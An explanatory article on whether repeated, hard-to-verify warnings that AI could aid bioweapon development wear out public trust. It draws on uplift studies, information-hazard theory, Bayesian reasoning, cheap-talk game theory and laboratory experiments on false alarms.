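# Warning fatigue and the cry-wolf effect in AI-biothreat warnings the public cannot check

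## Why AI-biothreat warnings are hard to check, and the case that they wear out trust

An AI-biothreat warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence could help someone make or use a biological weapon, intended to get listeners to take precautions. Company executives, biosecurity researchers and government officials have issued such warnings repeatedly since 2023, often withholding the evidence because publishing it might help an attacker. Critics expect journalists and policymakers to lose trust in alarms that outsiders cannot confirm, and then to ignore a later warning that rests on better evidence.

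Research on hazard warnings has two terms that fit this worry. The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, occurs when people respond less to a warning because they believe earlier ones were false. Warning fatigue occurs when people respond less because they have received many warnings, whether or not those were accurate. For example, residents who receive an accurate flood warning every week may stop responding out of fatigue.

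### What the warnings claim

Most of these warnings rest on a claim about uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what existing tools provide. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes one way to measure uplift in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards off. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. This trial tested only written plans. In a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, where eight people carried out basic protocols, Anthropic saw no uplift, though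 it acknowledged that eight people were too few to settle the matter.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn set two conditions that a claim of uplift should meet before anyone bans a model over it. The model must supply information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or YouTube, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to building a weapon. Many sceptics doubt that missing information is such an obstacle. In *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, said that an AI model cannot replicate the hands-on skill gained in a laboratory.

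Some warnings are also about AI helping novices, while others are about it helping people who already have the skills. When Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it said that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic scientific or technical background. Most of the biosecurity experts who speak in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worry more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist. The warnings also concern different tools. A chatbot explains and troubleshoots, while a biological design tool, such as a model that learns directly from DNA, can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. In Enikos' *New York Times* digest of September 2026, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy says that models like Claude currently have a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk, though specialised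 biology models could change that.

A trial can therefore refute one version of the claim without testing the other. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, and Transformer reports that help from a mid-2025 chatbot made no significant difference. That is evidence against the claim that chatbots helped novices at that date, but it has no bearing on the claim about the virologist. A headline about AI bioweapons covers both claims, so a reader may well doubt the second because the first failed.

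### Who warns, and who can act

Some of the warnings come from senior government officials. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of AI-formulated bioweapons in November 2023. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could make existing biological weapons more dangerous or new ones easier to create, according to Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026). Scientists also speak to the press. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) relayed a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. In June 2026 AI executives and scientists signed an open letter asking for stricter controls on the manufacture of synthetic DNA.

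The companies' warnings are hard to take at face value because the companies sell the product, hold the test results, and now help pay for the remedy. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm that warns against its own product can look either unusually honest or as if it is advertising. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that some people praised industry insiders for their foresight, while others called their warnings a hoax or a marketing stunt.

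The *AI x Bio Statement* (2025), hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on safeguards. In practice, few people have anything to do in response. Legislators can require DNA suppliers to screen orders, officials can fund defences, companies can block requests, and journalists decide how much any of these people hear about the threat. In warning research, compliance means doing what a warning advises, such as going down to the cellar when a tornado is coming. Complying with an AI-biothreat warning means casting a vote or approving a budget line, perhaps months later and mostly for the sake of other people. A policymaker who cannot see the danger has to rely on the warner's credibility, which is how much a listener lets a source's word change their beliefs.

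### Why the evidence stays out of sight

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this standard definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), which also sorts such hazards by type. Three of the types fit AI and biology. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general approach that a capable person could turn into a method without further help. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which published facts matter.

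A company that tests its model for biological misuse may produce dangerous data, in the model's answers, and dangerous ideas, in the list of steps at which the model helped. Announcing the results also draws attention to the threat, so even a warning that contains no evidence carries some risk. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because it had noticed American concern about bioterrorism.

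Lewis and colleagues also ask who the likely misusers are. If they are few and sophisticated, easily discovered information can circulate, since they probably have it or would soon find it. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even easily discovered information can be risky, because many of them would not find it on their own. Warnings that chatbots could help novices concern this second group. These are the warnings people doubt most, so public proof would do the most good here, but the case against publishing it is also strongest.

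Warners therefore offer substitutes, such as summaries, redacted papers and closed briefings. Anthropic announced in 2023 that outside biologists had spent more than 150 hours probing Claude for harmful biological information, but it declined to comment further when Matsakis asked about the findings. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a scientist deliberately left out citations and told readers so, reasoning that each link to a public hazard makes dangerous detail a little easier for everyone to reach. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, went to brief government officials beside the White House in 2023. He brought a dozen test tubes holding ingredients for a pandemic agent and said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Only the officials in the room could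 question him, so the public has to rely on accounts of the briefing.

Withholding can also hide a mistake, as happened with botulinum toxin H. In 2013 researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. For that reason, they sought and got permission to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners, but it also sharply limited how many groups could work on a treatment or test the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. The researchers seem to have acted responsibly, but their caution made the error harder to find. A commentary on the case, which Lewis and colleagues quote, condemned scientists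 who impede competitors for commercial or professional motives. Outsiders cannot tell from a redaction whether scientists acted from such motives or from prudence.

Even if the companies published everything they hold, gaps would remain. Governments know more about who wants such weapons, and Transformer quotes Anthropic's admission that restrictions on access leave it with a limited understanding of the threat actors. Outsiders can most easily compare results from automatically graded question sets, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes their implications for real danger as uncertain. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also discusses the gap between a test score and the overall risk of an attack. After Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked several suspicious research requests, the biodefence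 scholar Gregory Koblentz said that nobody could determine what connection, if any, they had to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* lists what Koblentz would want to see, including the researcher's publications, institution and funding. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge has held attackers back.

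### Unverifiable, unfalsifiable and false

An unverifiable warning is one whose evidence outsiders cannot inspect, whether or not the warning is true. An unfalsifiable warning is worded so that no later event could contradict it. A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen. People regularly confuse the three, and the argument that warnings wear out trust depends on how often they do so.

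The claim about botulinum toxin H could not be verified while the sequence stayed secret, but anyone with a strain and the antitoxins could refute it, and other laboratories did. McCallum's warning that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons is unfalsifiable, at least as the press reported it, because it gives no date or threshold. A century without an attack would be compatible with it. He may have excellent evidence, but intelligence services do not usually publish theirs.

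Company warnings are often statements about the company's own uncertainty. Anthropic said it could not rule out uplift from Opus 4. Even if Opus 4 gives novices no uplift, that statement was true when Anthropic made it, and Epoch AI concluded that the company was largely justified in taking the precautions that followed. Anthropic also places AI and biological risk among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, so by its own account the most likely outcome after a warning is that nothing happens. A year without an incident doesn't show that a warning was mistaken, because people may have heeded it and prevented the harm, which outsiders cannot distinguish from a false alarm.

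### The argument in five premises

The case that these warnings wear out trust comes down to five premises, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Companies, researchers and officials issue the warnings again and again. The dated record since 2023 bears on this.
2. Outsiders cannot check them. Setting each warning beside what its issuer published bears on this.
3. Listeners come to count unconfirmed warnings as false. Models of belief show whether they ought to, and press coverage and policy debates give some sign of whether they do.
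4. Trust in the warners therefore falls. Laboratory experiments that expose people to false alarms at a controlled rate bear on this.
5. Lower trust weakens the response to a later warning, even one with better evidence. Field studies of tornado, hurricane and flood warnings bear on this, as does the history of earlier alarms about biological attack.

*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay on a personal website, argues that AI laboratories lose credibility by implying extraordinary danger while controlling the evidence, the framing and the timing. Writers sympathetic to those giving the warnings disagree. They say the warnings were mostly about a possibility and hardly ever included a dated prediction that then failed.

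*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, makes part of this argument. It treats RAND's finding that the language models of the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack as close to a reversal of RAND's earlier tone, and concludes that governments should not regulate early. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment with a similar null result, but interprets it as a measurement of weaker models and considers the finding updated by later results.

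That disagreement is about premise 3. If listeners treat an unconfirmed warning as "unknown", they have no reason to think worse of the person who issued it, however many such warnings they hear, and premise 4 loses its support. Repetition might still dull their response through fatigue. The critics' conclusion would then be right for a reason unrelated to trust, and better evidence would not fix the fatigue.

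If a later warning comes with evidence that outsiders can inspect, they do not need to trust the source, so its lost credibility should not matter much. Premise 5 therefore holds only if listeners no longer bother to look at the evidence, or if the later warning has better evidence that is still secret. Information hazards make secrecy quite likely, since more convincing proof that a model can help build a weapon may also be more useful to someone who wants one.

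## What a listener can conclude when no outcome is ever seen

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that listeners come to count unconfirmed warnings as false. Whether they would be right to do so is partly a question of probability. The public usually sees nothing happen after an AI-biothreat warning. This could be because the warning was mistaken, but it could also be because the warning was correct about a small risk, luck prevented harm, a precaution worked, or the warning was about secret test results that no public event could confirm.

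### Five ways for nothing to happen

Suppose a security service warns a city that a group will release anthrax on the city's underground railway on a certain weekend, but no such group exists and no attack happens. This is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it counts heavily against the service because the service predicted an event at a specific place and date.

A company might warn that there is a 5% chance someone will use its model to start an outbreak within three years. If no outbreak happens in that time, this hardly counts against the warning, because the company itself thought that was the most likely result.

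*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event with a nontrivial chance of ending in disaster that does not do so "because good fortune intervenes". A biological example might be a group that grows a pathogen with a chatbot's help and then loses the culture to contamination. Nobody falls ill, but a listener who hears of it should worry more, because it shows that people are trying to grow pathogens this way. If such failed attempts are ten times as likely when the warner is right as when the warner is wrong, a listener who gave the warner a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 91% after hearing of one.

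People often become less cautious after learning of a near miss that did no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about earlier near misses and then presented them with a hurricane threat. Those who had read about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing about the past or had read about a near miss whose bad side was obvious. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the comforting interpretation "resilient", meaning that the system held, and the worrying one "vulnerable", meaning that disaster almost happened. The public may never get the chance to interpret a failed biological plot either way, because an intelligence service that knows of it may keep it secret.

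A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a warning persuades DNA suppliers to screen their orders, a supplier turns away a would-be attacker, and the attacker gives up. The public sees only another year without an attack. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes this pattern, in which the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. One of its examples is a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never came. One reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that reduced the use of ozone-depleting substances. Historians can point to that treaty, but a supplier that refuses a DNA order may never learn what the customer wanted it for.

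Some warnings have no outcome that the public could see, even in principle. A company may announce that, in secret tests, its model helped people plan a weapon. Whether an attack follows has almost no bearing on that claim. The test results could be sound even if no attacker ever uses the model, or flawed even if an attack comes by some other route.

### How much a quiet period should change a listener's mind

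Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

All the numbers in the examples below are invented to show how large the effects are under stated assumptions, and are not estimates of the real danger.

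Suppose a company gives a 5% chance of an AI-assisted outbreak within three years and, for simplicity, that the only alternative is a zero chance. A listener who is initially 50% confident that the company is right then sees three years without an outbreak. This had a 95% chance of happening if the company was right and a 100% chance if it was wrong, so the odds that it was right fall from 1 to 0.95 and the listener's confidence falls from 50% to 48.7%. After ten such warnings about separate three-year periods, all without an outbreak, confidence falls to about 37%. It would take 43 such periods, or 129 years, for confidence to drop below 10%.

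If the company had said 90% instead, a single quiet period would have cut the belief to about 9%. A confident warner can therefore quickly and deservedly lose credibility. But if people took precautions that lowered the chance from 90% to 5%, the quiet period was almost certain whether or not the warning was right, and the belief should fall only to 48.7%.

The ten warnings also have to cover different periods. If ten companies each give a 5% chance of the same outbreak in the same three years, the listener has only one quiet period to learn from, and the belief should still be 48.7%. Critics who compare the number of warnings with the number of attacks, which is zero, are counting the same evidence many times.

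Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works through a similar case. A listener who starts out 50% confident that each round carries a 2% danger, rather than none, should still be 48.5% confident after three quiet rounds. The essay also argues that when a warner loses all credibility, listeners should return to what they believed before the warning. If a pundit wrongly predicts a dictator's imminent death, that is no reason to think the dictator is healthier than others his age. Likewise, a listener who decides to ignore AI companies altogether should return to their earlier estimate of the risk of biological attack, and has no reason to go lower.

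The post also discusses dangers that grow. A doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug, then not to exceed 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient ignores each warning, comes to no harm, and concludes that the doctor is a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. If AI models resemble the drug, with each generation more helpful to an attacker than the last, a listener can conclude very little about a stronger model from a quiet year with a weaker one. If the danger stays level, each quiet year is further evidence against a high risk, and a person who keeps announcing one should lose credibility.

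Much of the disagreement is over which of the two describes AI and biological weapons. Sceptics who think hands-on laboratory skill is the real obstacle would expect better chatbots to raise the danger slowly or not at all, so they give more weight to the years without an attack.

### The boy who cried 5%

Woods (2022) turned the low-probability case into a fable, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. A boy cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, see no wolf, and call him an alarmist. Fewer of them come the next time, and on the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats the whole village. Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and should not treat them as strong evidence against it. The fable's real-world examples are SARS and H1N1, scares that left people complacent before COVID-19. (H1N1 is a poor fit,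 since it did become a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than many had feared.)

The parable's arithmetic is right, but the villagers also have a case. As one reader pointed out, if the boy shouts that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, they will learn to ignore him, just as people ignore oversensitive car alarms.

Another worry is that no single outcome can prove someone wrong if they only ever warn of a 5% chance. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* accepts that unlikely disasters are worth warning about. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attack. But it also points out that this gives the alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms", and it proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them.

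Scoring works because a large set of low-probability forecasts can be refuted, even though a single one cannot. If a warner makes a hundred independent 5% forecasts and is right about the odds, the chance that none of the events will happen is only 0.6%. A hundred misses would therefore be strong evidence that the warner's forecasts were too high.

Biothreat warnings rarely let a warner build a track record, because that requires numbers and dates for many separate events, and most of the warnings use words such as "could" or "cannot rule out". In the comments under the cry-wolf essay, one reader suggested that vagueness is therefore the winning strategy. Another replied that if all of a person's predictions are unfalsifiable, listeners should consider that person a useless predictor from the start and never revise that view. On that account, such a warner has no credibility to lose. Premise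 4, that trust in the warners falls, can then hold only if listeners trusted them for some reason other than their forecasts, such as their expertise or their access to secret tests.

### When the evidence is private

When a warner makes a claim about secret tests, the listener's evidence is that the warner chose to speak. That evidence is weaker the more readily the warner would have spoken without good grounds.

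Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has real evidence of uplift. A company with such evidence would issue a warning 90% of the time. A company without it would still do so 60% of the time, perhaps out of caution or because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. A warning then multiplies the listener's odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5, which raises the belief only modestly, from 20% to 27%. If the company says nothing, the belief falls to about 6%.

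Suppose an outside reviewer examines the secret evidence, endorsing 80% of the real cases and wrongly endorsing 20% of the empty ones. An endorsement raises the listener's belief from 27% to 60%, and a refusal lowers it to about 9%, even though the listener has seen no test results. Most of the gain depends on the reviewer's willingness to refuse, since a reviewer who endorsed everything would leave the belief at 27%. The officials whom Rocco Casagrande briefed with his test tubes in 2023 were well placed to act as reviewers for the public, had they announced their conclusions.

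If a year then passes without confirmation, how much that should count against the company depends on how likely confirmation was. If real evidence had a 30% chance of coming out within the year, through a leak or a published study, the listener's belief should fall from 27% to 21%. If it had only a 5% chance, because everyone who holds the data has good reason to keep it secret, the belief should fall only to about 26%. The 5% figure seems closer to the truth for details that could help an attacker. The general conclusion that a model gives uplift is less dangerous to release, and a listener could reasonably expect an independent laboratory to reach it eventually. Premise 3 therefore has some force for that general conclusion, but almost none as a rule for every unconfirmed warning.

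### Warners who have something to gain

Economists study the company's side of this as "cheap talk", meaning messages the listener cannot verify, from a sender who gives up nothing by sending them and cares what the listener does next.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be bored in an easy job when her ability is high, and miserable in a hard one when it is low, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin think people take words at their usual meaning and then assess credibility by asking "Why would she want me to think that?"

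*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper that founded the study of cheap talk, considers senders who want to exaggerate a little. Such a sender can still inform the listener, but only coarsely, because the sender in effect reports which of several ranges the truth lies in. The *Cheap Talk* entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics adds that the message gets noisier as the expert's bias grows and that the listener can learn more by consulting other experts.

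If warnings bring an AI company publicity, or rules that hurt smaller rivals, it has a reason to warn whatever the evidence, like the Sally who always wants the better-paid job. If warnings frighten customers and attract regulators, it has reasons to warn only when it is worried. Both are probably true to some degree, and the 60% in the example above represents that mixture. If a listener is convinced that the company would warn 90% of the time with or without evidence, a warning should leave their 20% estimate unchanged.

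*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. In the simplest disclosure models, the listener can assume the worst about anything left out, because a sender with good evidence would show it. With biological weapons, secrecy makes the listener's position worse by undermining that inference, since the best evidence is also the most hazardous to publish.

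Listeners may be able to catch a biased warner over time without ever learning the truth. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012) considers a sender who wants the same response whatever the facts, which makes a single exchange useless. Over many rounds, the listener can act on the sender's announcements while keeping count of them, and stop listening if they lean obviously one way. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) extends the idea to a listener who never sees the facts and a sender who never sees what the listener did.

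In Jain's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, each equally likely to be the good one, and prefers the second whatever the facts. The lawmaker can set a quota that lets the think tank recommend the second reform in two thirds of cases. Once the quota is used up, he treats any further recommendation of the second reform as if it were for the first. The think tank then gains nothing by recommending the second reform in the wrong cases, and the lawmaker does better by following its recommendations than by ignoring them, even though he never learns whether a reform worked. Jain notes that earlier theorists, using a stricter definition of equilibrium, had found that repetition does not help the adviser in this way. His result allows small lapses, because the lawmaker must sometimes follow the quota against his own judgement.

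This gives a listener a rational reason to lose trust in frequent warnings even without seeing any outcomes. Suppose a policymaker thinks that one new AI model in five is dangerous and hears warnings about nine in ten. Even if every dangerous model is among them, at least seven of the nine warnings are false. But nobody can check the one-in-five estimate. Jain's model also has a known long-run frequency for each state of the world, while the share of dangerous AI models may be rising. A policymaker who accepts only a fixed quota of warnings might stop listening just as the danger arrived.

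### A model of evacuation orders

An honest warner can wear out listeners too, if the two sides weigh missed threats against false alarms differently. One commenter on the cry-wolf essay imagined a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, with neighbours for whom it is only ten times worse. The twentieth false alarm is still worthwhile to the shepherd, but not to the neighbours who have to respond.

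*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) presents a game-theory model of this conflict. An authority receives a threat or all-clear signal from an imperfect detector, then decides whether to order an evacuation. A worker sees the order but not the signal, knows how accurate the detector is, and decides whether to leave.

The authority may want people to leave even after an all-clear, while the worker would leave only after a threat signal. In that case, if the worker always obeyed, the authority would order evacuations all the time. Its orders would then carry no information, and the worker would stay put. Instead, the authority orders an evacuation after every threat signal and after some all-clears, and the worker obeys only some of the time. Rigos and colleagues call this the cry-wolf effect.

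Their worked example has a threat probability of 1 in 2,000 and a loss of $1.5 million if disaster strikes. Each evacuation costs the worker $200 and the authority $100, plus another $20 for giving the order. They report full obedience when the detector is right 70% of the time, the cry-wolf effect at 80%, and full obedience again at 90%. The figures don't quite support the result at 80%. Avoiding a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $1.5 million is worth $750, so a worker who could do so for $200 would leave on any order.

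If an evacuation costs the worker $1,000 and everything else stays the same, the model does produce the effect. With a detector that is right 80% of the time, the authority orders an evacuation after about 60% of all-clears, and the worker obeys 23% of its orders. At 70% accuracy, the worker obeys only 9% of them. At 90% accuracy, the authority trusts an all-clear enough not to override it, so it orders evacuations only after threat signals and the worker always obeys.

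Making orders more expensive can also restore obedience. With a detector that is 80% accurate, raising the cost of an order from $20 to $90 stops the authority from ordering evacuations after all-clears, and people fully obey again. Rigos and colleagues call this wasteful compared with a better detector, since the extra money buys only credibility. They also advise authorities to announce their drills, because an unannounced drill makes real orders less credible.

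A company that "cannot rule out" uplift resembles an authority with a detector of middling accuracy. Better tests of how much models can help an attacker would make the company more credible, provided that listeners know the tests have improved. Listeners also have some reason to give more weight to a delayed product or restrictions on paying customers than to a press release, because those actions cost the company much more. The analogy is limited because the game describes a single encounter in which the worker knows the odds and the detector's accuracy, whereas a legislator listening to an AI company knows neither. Workers in the game also disobey because they reason correctly about the authority's incentives, not because they remember earlier false alarms.

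### Whether lost trust spoils a later warning

The same arithmetic can test premise 5, that lost trust weakens the response to a later warning. Suppose years of unconfirmed warnings have lowered a listener's belief in the threat from 20% to 5%. This assumption favors the critics, because discrediting the warner should only return the listener to their original belief.

Someone then publishes evidence that is 50 times more likely to exist if the threat is real than if it is not. The listener's belief rises from 5% to about 72%, but without the earlier loss it would have reached 93%. A legislator who acts only above 80% would therefore now hold back, while one who acts above 50% would vote the same way in both cases. For the belief to rise from 5% to 93%, the evidence would have to be almost 240 times more likely if the threat is real.

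The listener's conclusions change when the evidence stays secret. The table covers the company and the reviewer from the earlier example, assuming that the company has real evidence if and only if the threat is real.

| What the later warning comes with | Belief, starting from 20% | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The company's word | 27% | 7% |
| The company's word and a reviewer's endorsement | 60% | 24% |
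| Public evidence, 50 times likelier if the threat is real | 93% | 72% |

When a warning comes with an endorsement but no public evidence, the loss of trust lowers a listener's estimate of the threat from more likely than not to about one in four. Premise 5 is therefore much stronger for warnings that outsiders cannot check, which are the warnings at issue.

Even the bottom row applies only if the listener examines the evidence. An official has to decide whether to open a technical report before knowing what is in it. Suppose a real threat would produce convincing evidence half the time and an unreal one 1% of the time. An official who initially thinks the threat is 20% likely to be real should expect about an 11% chance that the report will be convincing, and one who starts at 5% should expect about 3.5%. If studying the report takes two days, the second official may reasonably leave it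 unopened, and even strong evidence in it would then not change that official's estimate.

*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) treats attention as an effort that a listener makes only if the information might change a decision. It finds that when this effort is known and small, a sender does best to provide more information as the effort rises, since otherwise the listener will not bother. A company that holds hazardous evidence may not be able to provide more.

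## Warning fatigue, habituation and lost trust in laboratory experiments

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much they should still trust a warner whose earlier warnings came to nothing. Psychologists have studied what people actually do, mostly by giving volunteers a routine task and an alarm that is often wrong. Their experiments bear on premise 4, that trust in the warners falls, and partly on premise 5, that lower trust weakens the response to a later warning.

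### Four reasons to stop listening

A legislator's aide who receives a monthly briefing on AI and biological weapons might be filing it unread by the twentieth. Several things could explain this, and each calls for a different remedy.

She may have habituated, meaning that her attention to a repeated stimulus has declined, as it does with a ticking clock. This doesn't depend on her opinion of the briefings and should happen even if they are all accurate. Her attention should recover when the stimulus changes, so a redesigned briefing or a six-month gap might get her reading again.

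Someone who receives these warnings may be suffering from warning fatigue, which depends on the total number of warnings she gets, including those about cyberattacks, bird flu and stolen uranium. If so, a new layout or greater accuracy would not help much. She would need fewer warnings overall, which no single warner can ensure while the others keep sending theirs.

If the cause is the cry-wolf effect, she believes that earlier briefings were false. Her response should depend on what share of them she thinks were false, so twenty briefings that proved accurate would make her more attentive. More accurate briefings would help, and so would evidence she could check herself.

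She may also distrust the sender's motives, perhaps because the briefings come from a company that sells the model. If so, she might have discounted even the first briefing, before any false alarm. The same claim from someone with nothing to gain should persuade her more.

Researchers do not always distinguish these explanations. In *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*, Major and Atwood note that people often use the two terms in the title interchangeably. The experiments described here mostly vary the share of alarms that are false, so they provide far more evidence about the cry-wolf effect than about habituation, fatigue or distrust of motive.

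### Electric shocks and unreliable alarms

Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) began the modern study of the subject with experiments on people who expected an electric shock. Three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes in which to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as warning A began. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective behaviour depended mainly on when people made this decision, so in a further experiment he changed how long they had to decide.

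Other experiments in the series varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) writes that the response to another warning usually does not decrease if the public understands why a false alarm happened. That remedy is hard to apply to AI-biothreat warnings. A weather service can explain that a storm turned out to sea, but a company whose warning rested on secret tests may be unable to explain what it got wrong without describing the tests.

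Breznitz also distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, such as enemies, who can exploit false alarms by causing them on purpose or by waiting until the defenders have stopped reacting. Someone planning a biological attack is a cynical danger.

A decade later, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how closely people's responses follow an alarm's accuracy. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

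Matching one's response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers 75% of them, with no way to tell which are true, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). But someone who matches and believes that one warning in four is true still acts on one in four, whereas Aesop's villagers stopped responding.

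Bliss and colleagues also marked the alarms green, yellow or red to show their urgency. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), the dissertation the article is based on, Bliss reported that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed the response rate only modestly.

### What happens when people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which a total of 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. About six containers a minute went through a quality check. A red light meant the system judged a container faulty, and the student then had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. Students gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

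For every group, the alarm system flagged 80% of faulty containers and mistakenly flagged 40% of sound ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%. About one alarm in ten was correct when 5% of containers were faulty, compared with nine in ten when 81% were. The same detector therefore seems far less reliable when the danger is rare, and biological attacks are very rare.

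Before the experiment, the students practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. Then the experimenters told them exactly how often the alarm was right. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

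The group averages looked like probability matching because they combined people who had given up on the alarm with people who still answered it, often more than its accuracy justified. Likewise, if policymakers respond to 40% of warnings on average, all of them may be somewhat sceptical, or more than half may have stopped responding.

Fatigue cannot explain the result, because the students who saw fewer alarms ignored more of them. Given the detector's error rates, students with the most reliable alarms would have seen about 72 red lights per hundred containers, and they answered almost all of them. Students with the least reliable alarms would have seen about 42, and by the second half of the experiment they answered only 16% of them.

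Ignoring the alarms was also sensible under the scoring rules. Responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one each lost two points, so when fewer than half of the alarms were true and participants could not tell which, ignoring them all gave the best score. Manzey and colleagues call this choice rational, "albeit not with respect to safety".

In the second experiment, 80 students did the same job but could click a button to see an image of the container's heat, which always revealed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the sums. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and most students kept checking although most checks revealed a false alarm. This group made the right decision on 98% of its alarms, compared with 87% for students whose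 alarms were 90% true, because those students often obeyed without looking. Checking took time, so students with unreliable alarms completed fewer chemical orders than their counterparts in the first experiment, about 61 compared with 75.

Manzey and colleagues then tried to discourage students from checking. With 60 new students, they made each check take about 14 seconds, which reduced checking slightly but did not change the overall pattern. With another 60, they added a third task, which brought back some of the cry-wolf effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

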